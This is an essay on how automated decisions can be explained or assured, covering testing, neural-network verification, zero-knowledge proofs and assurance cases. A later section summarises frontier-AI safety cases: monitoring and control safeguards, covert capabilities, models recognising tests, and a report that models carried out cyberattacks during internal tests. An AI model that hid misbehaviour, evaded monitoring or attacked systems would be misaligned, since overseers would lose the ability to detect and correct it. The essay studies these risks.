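In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network's "area under the curve" was 0.954, which means it would rank a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. Durán reads the score as the network being right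 about 95% of the time, which is not strictly what it measures, but the score is very high on either reading.

Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network had merely memorised the photographs. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They considered lighting, camera angles and clothing too. Satisfied with the results, they announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

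Durán argues that the researchers had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, and calls work of this kind "just a bunch of data analysis". Who counts as a criminal depends on the law, and understanding crime takes psychology and social science. The network used none of this knowledge. It found a pattern in facial measurements and attached the word "criminal" to it.

The check with random labels shows that the two sets of photographs differed in some consistent way, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. A network that had picked up on a difference in how the photographs were taken would have passed the same check.

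The score is also a poor guide to how the network would perform in use. Roughly four in ten of the photographs showed people labelled as criminals, a far higher share than one would meet in the street. Suppose the police used a network that was right 95% of the time about criminals and non-criminals alike on a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the 9,900 other people, so more than four in five of the people it flagged would be innocent.

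Durán thinks an explanation would not have helped, because it is circular to justify the network's output by citing the functions that produced it. But he allows that someone could use an explanation to argue that the network had ignored everything relevant to crime. This seems a significant concession, because an explanation showing that the network was responding to shirt collars, for example, would have quickly discredited the whole project. Still, a competent reviewer could have rejected the classifier without an explanation, by asking what reason there was to expect criminals to have different faces.

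Durán accepts an output that rests on data analysis alone if the relevant experts later test it, as they would test a proposed drug in clinical trials. This condition addresses the apparent unfairness of demanding a theory from Wu and Zhang when nobody demanded one for paracetamol. Doctors can test paracetamol by finding out whether a patient's pain has gone, but it is hard to see what the equivalent test would be for Wu and Zhang's face classifier. The obvious check on the label "criminal" is the record of arrests and convictions, which partly reflects whom the police chose to pursue.

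### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues claim that people can trust a model nobody can explain if it is both reliable and justifiable. By "justifiable" they mean that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They add this requirement because people can be treated badly even when a model is accurate.

They illustrate the distinction between motivating and normative reasons with a man who gives blood because he thinks he may have an infection and knows the donation service will test for it. His motivating reason explains what he did but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

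Babic and colleagues think post-hoc explanations purport to give motivating reasons but don't. LIME, for example, explains why a person was refused by fitting a simple model to the complex one near that person's case. The simple model would be different for someone else, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere. Babic and colleagues would rather give people normative reasons, which do not depend on knowing what went on inside the model.

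Babic and colleagues cite appeal courts as a precedent. An appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether it made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge, who may not know himself. They concede that she would want to know if he had taken a bribe, but this exception matters more than they suggest. People care about the real cause of a decision when that cause might be improper, and this is a common worry with AI. An applicant who suspects that a bank's model penalises her for her ethnic background is like a litigant who suspects a bribe. She will not be satisfied to hear that there are also respectable reasons for refusing her.

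Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney. An algorithm has ranked him low in the queue, and he wants to know why. To justify his position, the people responsible would have to compare him with other patients on how badly each needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long each would live afterwards. They might also insist that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

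Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme queue of 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health apart from needing a kidney, and 50 White patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The algorithm gives the first 50 places to the White patients. Tom, who is Black, is 57th, and anyone can see from the queue, without examining the model, that his place is very hard to justify. Babic and colleagues conclude that whether the same queue would be acceptable if it came from a random draw depends on the setting. Drawing lots might be a fair way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary times.

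Transparency would not make a bad rule acceptable either. Suppose the queue followed a simple, published rule that was fair except that it reduced a patient's chances by a tenth if he drove a red sports car. Everyone would understand this rule, and they would trust it less because they understood it.

The queue example is persuasive because the pattern is so stark. A more typical queue would mix patients of all ages and races, and any injustice would be hard to see in the results. The commitment never to count race is also a rule about what goes into a decision, so nobody can confirm that a hospital has kept it by looking only at who got a kidney. Leaving race out of the data would not be enough either, as with the ventilator networks. To justify Tom's place fully, the hospital would need to know something about how the model works.

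Babic and colleagues want individuals to have more than general assurances. They think someone in Tom's position might have a right to a justification of his own place in the queue. For less sensitive decisions, people could apply for a justification as they would for an appeal. For very frequent decisions, such as automated trades in financial markets, expecting a justification would make no sense. Babic and colleagues also want humans to provide the justifications, since they doubt that a machine can settle conflicts between values.

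Their view resembles one that Robbins defended in 2019. As Babic and colleagues report it, Robbins holds that the decision needs explaining, not the doctor or algorithm that made it. He also objects to requiring explicable machine learning, because people can judge whether an algorithm used acceptable considerations only if they already know which ones are acceptable, and in that case they don't need machine learning to make the decision. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each. A law school might agree to admit students on college grades and an entrance test alone, and still use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

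This answers Robbins when there is a short list of considerations. It helps less when a model finds its own patterns in thousands of facts about each person, because nobody has agreed that those facts should count.

### Is a right to explanation necessary?

Karlan and Kugelberg attack the right to explanation more directly. They examine several versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that citizens are owed reasons they can all accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to give people what they want from it.

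For the refused loan applicant, a right to explanation would be superfluous if she could already inspect her file, correct it and have the bank look again. It would be impossible to satisfy if nobody could work out how the model reached its result. It would be second best to regular audits if they caught unlawful discrimination that applicants could never detect from their own letters. Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy.

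They grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified individual decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

It is hard to know how many mistakes only an explanation would reveal, because they don't appear in anyone's figures until someone provides explanations. Kyle Behm would probably never have found out about the personality test if a friend had not told him his score. Even if such mistakes are rare, that is a doubtful reason to deny people a right to explanations. Courts let every defendant answer the evidence, even though the answer changes the verdict in only some trials. The cost of explaining every decision still matters, and Karlan and Kugelberg would have a good case if audits and appeals caught almost everything that explanations would, but nobody can assume that they do.

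### The charge of a double standard

Human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of AI hold it to a standard no person could meet. They quote a researcher who says a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one. The checker would not give grooming as a reason. He might not even know it had influenced him, because people are often wrong about their own motives and invent respectable reasons afterwards.

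Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms need not come with an account of their inner workings, much as Zerilli does in the case of the council and its ban on tall buildings. They still favour some sort of right to explanation, but their argument indirectly supports assurance. A bank trusts its loan officers, even though the reasons they give may be false, because it trained them, supervises them and knows how their past loans turned out. If that evidence is good enough for trusting a person, it should count for something when judging a model.

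Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but argues that its opacity is more worrying. Human minds evolved slowly in similar conditions, so their hidden workings are fairly stable and similar across people. AI systems develop quickly, from very different data and with different goals. A prejudiced loan officer will discriminate in ways that people have learned to expect, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, for two kinds of situation.

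Hill is right that the two kinds of opacity differ, and the difference is a good reason to look inside AI systems. It also makes assurance harder, because testers have to guess where a system might go wrong, and they guess badly when its mistakes are unlike their own. Anyone persuaded by Hill should therefore ask for tougher testing as well as better explanations.

### What reliability leaves open

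Smart and colleagues accept much of the case for reliabilism. They think a reliable model can justify people in believing its outputs, and that calls for explanation may be misplaced if their purpose is to justify belief. But a parole board that uses a risk score has to decide whether to keep a prisoner locked up, as well as form a belief about him, and that decision needs a moral justification.

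Smart and colleagues argue that a moral justification requires that people can contest the decision and hold someone accountable for it. A reliable black box provides neither. A prisoner cannot argue with a risk model or tell it about a change in his circumstances that its developers did not anticipate. Smart and colleagues therefore recommend a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model that let people challenge its outputs and hold its designers and users accountable.

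This remedy is also a process. A bank could ask an assessor to examine its appeals procedure along with the model's accuracy. So Smart and colleagues have a good objection to the view that testing the model is enough, but a weaker one to process-level assurance in the full sense, which covers how people use a system. It is harder to say whether the prisoner could make a useful challenge without knowing the reasons for his score.

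Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion using a medical example. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are putting safety first, and both believe the algorithm. Its reliability does not settle whether to treat the baby immediately, so Durán and Jongsma regard it as necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

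### Who can judge that a process is reliable

According to computational reliabilism, people should rely on reliable algorithms, but most people cannot tell which ones are reliable. Schmidt and Blatt discuss this problem using the example of a rescue robot that police officers might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot recognises objects and maps radiation levels.

They argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system will be more careful. The radiation map is designed for solid sources, so it could mislead an officer in a laboratory where the contamination is not solid. Officers who know this can form reliable beliefs with the map, but others may be in danger, and an accuracy figure for the robot alone would not reflect this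 difference.

How reliable a process needs to be also depends on what is at stake. Schmidt and Blatt borrow an example from philosophy in which you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue and decide to make your deposit on Saturday instead, because you remember that the bank is open then. Your memory is good enough if missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, but you ought to check the opening hours if it would be a disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person knows, but a hospital or a police force can set stricter requirements for more dangerous uses without settling that question.

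Most users, and nearly all decision subjects, cannot make these assessments themselves. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that these people need certifiers, institutions that examine systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to expert scrutiny. Patients similarly take paracetamol on the word of people who have seen the evidence. Certifiers have to look inside the system, and for this they need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which sets out the main components, how they interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that even this will be enough in every sensitive case, and think that some uses may still require explanations.

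For the loan applicant, a certifier's approval would be considerably better than the bank's own word. But she would need to know what the certifier had approved. If the certifier had examined the model as an aid for trained loan officers who know its limits, the approval would not cover a bank that later let the model refuse people automatically.

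## How a decision process is assured

A certifier examining the lender's model would want to test it on past borrowers. She might also ask for mathematical proof that it behaves sensibly, and for evidence that the lender uses the model it submitted. An assurance case would then have to show how all this supports the conclusion that the model is good enough for its job.

### Testing on held-out cases

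To find out how often the model is wrong, the lender needs to test it on held-out data, which are records of past borrowers whose outcomes are known and that the developers did not use in training. Developers keep these records apart because a model can fit its training cases very well by learning coincidences in them, such as a run of defaults among people who applied on the same day.

Suppose the held-out data include 2,000 borrowers whom the model would approve, and 160 of them defaulted. The error rate among approvals is 8%. Another 2,000 borrowers would have given a slightly different figure, so the lender should also report a confidence interval. The usual formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives an interval from 6.8% to 9.2%. If the lender drew many samples of this size and calculated an interval from each,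 about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 16 defaults among only 200 borrowers, the rate would still be 8%, but the interval would run from 4.2% to 11.8%. To halve the width of an interval, the lender needs about four times as many borrowers.

The interval allows only for luck in which borrowers ended up in the sample, not for a recession. The rate for some groups of applicants can also be much higher than the overall rate. Developers can also spoil the test by using it too often. If they try fifty versions of the model and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the held-out cases, some of its advantage will be luck.

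Wrong refusals are harder to count. The lender can check how many past borrowers repaid loans that the model would have refused. But an earlier policy approved all these borrowers, so they may have been safer than the applicants it turned away.

Many credit models give each applicant a probability of default instead of a yes or no. Such a model is well calibrated if about 10% of the people to whom it gives a 10% chance of default do default, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose 500 held-out borrowers had predictions close to 10%, and 75 of them, or 15%, defaulted. The 95% interval for this group's default rate runs from about 12% to 18%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the lender has probably been charging these borrowers too little interest. A well-calibrated model can still be no help in choosing between applicants, for example if 8% of all borrowers default and the model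 gives everyone an 8% chance.

The lender also has to keep checking the model once it is in use. If the default rate is still 8%, about 80 of the next 1,000 borrowers will default, and the number would usually fall between 63 and 97. A count of 110 would be a strong sign that something had changed. But people can take a year or more to default, so the lender should also watch for earlier signs, such as a shift in applicants' incomes or in the share of applications approved. These signs can show that the applicants have changed, but not whether the model still predicts well. If the lender retrains the model, it has to test the new version too.

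According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), relying on a test of this kind requires a sound way of judging whether each result was correct, a sound test procedure, and confidence that the software tested is the software in use. For the lender, judging results means deciding who counts as a defaulter. The error rate could change a good deal depending on whether that includes someone who misses one payment and catches up the next month. Testing cannot show that the lender kept using the model it tested.

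### Proving a property for every input

A test covers only the cases in it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in some range. It requires the program itself and precise definitions of the range and the property.

Suppose the lender replaces its two limits with a score, which is twice the applicant's income minus three times her debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It approves anyone who scores 7 or more. The lender wants to be sure that it will approve everyone who earns between $60,000 and $80,000 and owes no more than $5,000. The lowest possible score in this group is 2 × 6 − 3 × 0.5 = 10.5, for someone with the lowest income, $60,000, and the highest debt, $5,000. Since 10.5 is above 7, the model approves everyone in the group, including people unlike anyone in the test data.

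Neural networks are harder to verify because they pass their inputs through many layers of sums, each followed by an operation that bends or cuts off the result. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can calculate the lowest and highest values each layer might produce and use that range to calculate the next layer's. These ranges usually become wider than necessary. If the final range is too wide to settle the matter, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller regions and repeats the process on each until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

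*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how these tools performed on the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

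The networks ranged widely in size. One set of problems used 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of a seven-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards. Another set used two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Because such networks are hard to verify, these two were limited to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Formal verification is therefore a realistic option for a credit model that is a small neural network, but not yet for a large language model as a whole.

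The lender could use it to prove, for example, that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal when nothing else changes. The competition tested verifiers on similar problems, including some about a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last.

For image classifiers, the property to be proved is usually that no small change to a picture's pixels alters the answer. Developers can train networks to make this easier to prove, but the results are still modest. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It classified 57.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 35.5% that the answer would also stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. When the permitted change was 2 steps, a network of the same design classified 83.5% correctly, and the verifier could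 prove that the answer would stay correct for 66.0%. Across six networks of this kind, the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, a more established tool called NeuralSAT 94 times, and an unfinished prototype 955 times. Some errors come from rounding, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch errors, and eventually want each tool to supply a proof that others can check. Until then, a careful lender should run more than one verifier.

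A bigger difficulty is choosing a property worth proving. Another set of problems in the competition concerned chatbots that must recognise when they are asked whether they are human. The researchers reworded such a question many times, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. A verifier can prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But someone could word the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

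*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about software in general. Verification can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification is lawful or good policy. The lender could prove that its model refuses everyone who owes more than $10,000 even if that limit were foolish.

### Proving that the lender followed its announced rules

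Kroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether an organisation actually uses the rules it has adopted. They mention American voting systems, which need certification before election officials may use them, though officials in many places have installed uncertified updates. The lender could similarly submit one model for testing and use another, or its staff could quietly make exceptions.

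Publishing the rules would not settle this, since applicants could still wonder whether the lender had applied them. Publication can also do harm. A tax authority that revealed how it chooses whom to audit would help people evade tax, and a lender may have trade secrets to protect. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose a method for proving procedural regularity while keeping the rules secret. Procedural regularity means that an organisation applied one set of rules, fixed in advance, in every case.

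It relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The lender puts its policy through a mathematical procedure that produces a short code, the commitment, and a separate opening key. Nobody can work out the policy from the code. With the key, anyone who sees the policy can confirm that it is the one the lender committed to, and the lender cannot feasibly find a different policy that would also match. For the refused applicant, the method would go like this:

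1. Before it takes any applications, the lender commits to its policy, which here means its two limits and the software that applies them. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When the applicant applies, the lender makes a second commitment to the data it uses about her and a third to its decision.
3. The lender gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, produces the committed decision. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else about the policy.
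4. She uses a program to check the proof, and compares the commitment to the policy with the one in the newspaper.
5. If she later takes the lender to court, the court can order it to open the commitments and show what was inside.

The applicant now knows that the lender did not change its limits after seeing her application and that no loan officer refused her on a whim. If other applicants' proofs use the same commitment, she also knows that the lender judged them by the same policy. This assurance is stronger than a promise from the lender, and it does not require her to trust an auditor.

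But she still doesn't know why the lender refused her. The proof does not reveal that the policy has an income limit or a debt limit, let alone what they are. It also doesn't show that the policy is good. A policy of refusing everyone whose surname begins with K would also pass, provided the lender had committed to it in time.

The data may also be wrong. If the lender's file left out her second job, the proof would correctly show that the policy refuses someone with the income in the file. It seems sensible for the lender to give her the opening key for her own data, so that she could check the figures without learning anything about the policy.

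Kroll and colleagues would extend the proofs to some properties of the policy itself. For instance, the lender's software could calculate each score twice, once with the applicant's gender changed, and prove that the two results match. This would show that gender did not directly affect her score, though other information about her might still act as a proxy for gender.

Decisions that involve chance need extra care, because a dishonest official could repeat a draw until he liked the result. In Iowa, a court convicted a lottery employee who had installed software on the computer that picked the winning numbers. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating every random choice from a single recorded number, called a seed. The seed should combine several sources, including some outside the organisation's control, such as a number each applicant writes on her form.

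### What the proofs cost

The lender's two limits would be easy to handle, but a machine-learning policy includes all of a model's parameters, and the proof has to cover every calculation the model performs. Most published measurements are for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove that LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, had correctly produced a single token (a word or part of a word). Another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to construct the proof for one pass through a model almost twice as large. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving. *DiFR* calls this impractical for commercial use.

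*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a better time for zkLLM on the seven-billion-parameter model, 388 seconds to construct a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. It also proposes a much lighter method that commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and takes about 12 milliseconds to check. But that method's proofs include some of the model's parameters, so a lender that used it would reveal part of what it wanted to keep secret. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the parameters hidden and saves time by proving each layer separately, so that many computers can work at once. Each layer's proof is only about 7 kilobytes.

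A typical credit model is far smaller than any of these, and it runs once for each applicant instead of once for each token. Its proofs should therefore take much less computation, though these figures do not show how much less. Proofs can also cover a model's test results as well as its individual decisions. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes research on "verifiable testing", in which a company proves, without revealing the model or the test data, that its model reached a certain accuracy or met a fairness measure. A lender could prove that it uses the model it tested by using the same commitment for the test and for its decisions.

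### Claims, evidence and doubts

None of these methods can show on its own that the model is good enough to refuse people. An assurance case combines their results in a single argument. It divides a claim about the system into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. Engineers developed assurance cases for dangerous installations such as nuclear plants, and the idea that a case needs an explicit argument as well as test reports dates from the 1970s.

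Bloomfield and Rushby think many assurance cases are too loose. In their version, Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one, not merely make it likely. This often requires adding what they call a side claim. For example, someone who argues that a system is safe because it can cope with five hazards also has to claim that there are no others, and find evidence for that. If the evidence isn't available yet, the side claim stays in the case so readers can see that evidence is missing.

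Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. One way to measure this is to take the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtract its probability if the claim is false, and divide by the sum of the two. Suppose the lender claims that its model works for people who apply today because it passed a test on borrowers from ten years ago. If a good model would pass this test 95% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, the measure is 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03, so passing is almost worthless as evidence. If a good model would pass a test on recent borrowers 95% of the time and a bad one only 20% of the time, the measure is 0.75 / 1.15, or about 0.65. They do not usually recommend putting numbers on these judgments, since rough estimates such as "low" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence.

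People who build a case for a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour, so Assurance 2.0 requires them to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support a claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. A case succeeds when its authors have dealt with every doubt they could find and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts may remain if the authors know about them and deliberately accept them.

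### A case for the lender

The lender's main claim might be that its model is good enough to decide applications for personal loans of up to $20,000 over the next year, provided that a member of staff reviews any refusal on request. A short version of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one in ten approved borrowers will default | The test on 2,000 held-out borrowers, with an interval of 6.8% to 9.2% | All of them borrowed when unemployment was low |
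| A higher income never leads to a refusal | A formal proof | The proof covers incomes only up to $200,000 |
| Every applicant faces the same policy | Published commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Staff may enter people's debts incorrectly |
| The records of who defaulted do not reflect past discrimination | A study of how the lender treated borrowers who fell behind | Branches in some districts gave borrowers less time to catch up |
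| The lender will notice if the model stops working | Monthly checks on applicants and defaults | Defaults can take more than a year to appear |

The claim about past discrimination, adapted from an example in the ICO's guidance, matters because a model trained on unfair records can accurately reproduce the unfairness. If the lender found that some branches had been quicker to declare a default, this would be a rebutting defeater. The objection about unemployment is an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the test cannot rule out a default rate above one in ten, not that the rate will be that high.

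The next step recommended in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is to gather evidence about each defeater until the lender can either refute or sustain it. The lender might refute the objection about unemployment by testing the model on people who borrowed during a recession. If the model did badly, the defeater would stand, and the lender would have to change the model, make a more modest claim or stop using the model.

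The case also needs a side claim that nothing outside the table could make the model unfit, which would be hard to defend. For instance, the table has no row about fraud, and applicants who guessed the income limit might overstate their income.

Authors can also use defeaters to make a weak case look strong. They might list a dozen feeble objections, refute them all and leave out the serious one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why someone raised each defeater, what it assumes and how much harm it could do. This record is especially important when the authors dismiss a defeater, because a reviewer can use it to check whether they had a good reason.

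### Published cases for frontier models

Several groups have tried to apply these methods to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists sketches and templates from the UK's AI Security Institute and others, including one for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. It notes that none of the work it cites on safety cases about alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) has been formally peer reviewed.

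Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published risk reports on its own systems. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That edition's longest argument concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings and is structured much like an assurance case.

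Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to misbehave without Anthropic finding out. Other claims concern misalignment. Anthropic judges the expected harm to be low both from misalignment it already knows about and from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. It considers severe, undiscovered misalignment that is pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour across most situations, to be very unlikely.

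Anthropic gives four reasons why it thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It then argues that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic could probably prevent it. Its safeguards include automated monitoring, reviews of code changes and restricted environments for running the models. Finally, it claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low and that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

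That last claim serves the same purpose as a side claim in Assurance 2.0, and it's just as hard to establish as the lender's claim that nothing is missing from its table. The claim about covert capabilities is even more important, because if the models could hide misbehaviour, clean test results would be weak evidence for almost everything else. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

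The argument is much less strict than Bloomfield and Rushby would like, because most of its claims are about what is likely. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to be able to prevent a catastrophe caused by unknown pervasive misalignment. For this danger, the case therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Nobody can estimate these probabilities from a record of past catastrophes the way a lender can measure its default rate on thousands of borrowers.

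Anthropic did change its conclusion when new evidence appeared. In August it raised its rating from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. SiliconANGLE reports that three of the company's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These incidents worked as a defeater should, although Anthropic itself decided how much they affected the rating.

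Outside reviewers can provide a check on such decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a different part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that the survey is weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, among other problems, an objection that Assurance 2.0 would class as an undercutting defeater.

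However, reviewers do not always see much of the underlying evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's review of the August argument was relatively lightweight and used only the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in the argument more easily than mistakes in the evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

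A well-written safety case can also mislead the people who commissioned it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the past, a good safety case showed that its writers understood the system. Developers now work under greater time pressure and can use AI to produce documents that seem coherent even if nobody understands them. Barrett and colleagues want whoever approves a system to show that they can explain the case, predict how the system will behave and say what they do not understand. They applied the idea to a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, and devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet tried the tests on anyone.

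## The case for combining the two

The lender's assurance case depends on a promise that staff will review any refusal on request. But a reviewer who cannot find out why the model refused someone can do little more than check the file for mistakes. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, contrasts a fixed blood-alcohol limit, which a court can apply without knowing the reason for it, with a recommended sentence, which a US federal judge must consider but may depart from. The judge cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from the recommendation without understanding its basis, and the lender's reviewer is in the same position.

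A process that relies on human review may therefore need explanations of single decisions to work. An applicant who receives an explanation also needs some assurance that the lender's way of producing explanations is sound. For reasons like these, several writers favor using both process-level assurance and explanations of single decisions, though they disagree about who should receive explanations and what they should cover.

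### Explanations as evidence for assurance

McDermid and colleagues treat explanation methods as one source of evidence in an assurance case, alongside tests. They doubt that anyone will check machine learning as rigorously as conventional safety-critical software, for which engineers write down each requirement and verify it at every stage. Assurance then needs other evidence, some of which can come from examining how a system reaches its decisions. The University of York's *Explainability*, which gives guidance on assurance, makes the ability to explain a system's decisions an objective in its own right. Regulators may ask for a justification of a particular decision, and developers may need to know why a system made a mistake before they can correct it.

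The two ventilator networks show how this evidence can help a hospital choose between models. McDermid and colleagues trained both on records of 1,839 intensive-care admissions, tested them on 231 others, and used a method called DeepLIFT to score each input's influence. Both networks relied heavily on a measure of how alert the patient was. One gave almost no weight to age, gender and ethnicity, and more weight than the other to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation, two factors doctors would normally consider. It was also slightly less accurate, so a hospital that went by accuracy alone would have chosen the other network.

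A match with medical knowledge is a reason to prefer a network, but not a very strong one. Radical mastectomy also matched the medical knowledge of its time. And DeepLIFT is a post-hoc method, so its scores could be wrong.

McDermid and colleagues use the scores to compare the networks and do not examine how a prediction is used in a patient's care. Their general account of who needs which explanation, and when, suggests how a hospital might use explanations over the life of such a system. Before the hospital uses the network on patients, a regulator would look at the scores for the network as a whole and ask whether the training data covered the right mix of patients. Developers could also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in a way that causes a mistake, and for training cases with an unusually large influence on the network. The regulator would use these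 findings to decide whether to approve the network.

When the network predicts that a patient is ready to come off the ventilator, the doctor needs an explanation of that prediction. The explanation might list the readings that most influenced the prediction or give a counterfactual, and she can check it against facts the network did not receive, such as a biopsy result. It also has to arrive in time to be useful. The DeepLIFT results took a minute or two on a modest computer, which is fast enough for a prediction about the next hour but too slow for someone whose car is braking. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers could use explanations in real time. For cars, they think it may be better to choose a more powerful model and keep explanations for investigating accidents.

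If a patient deteriorated after coming off the ventilator, investigators would want to explain both that prediction and the network's general behaviour, to find out whether the same thing could happen again. The hospital could also use explanations of everyday predictions to update its assurance case. If these showed that the network was relying on alertness scores that nurses had stopped recording carefully, the hospital would have a reason to doubt its original test results, perhaps before anyone had come to harm.

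### Why a rule is acceptable

A doctor who learns that a network relies on breathing depth will probably approve, because she can easily think of a reason why breathing depth should matter. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually judge explanations by intuition like this, often without realising it. Intuition works well for obvious mistakes, such as using snow to recognise wolves, but helps much less when a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas imagine a pneumonia model that relies on whether a patient has skin cancer. A doctor could neither dismiss this as an error nor make sense of it.

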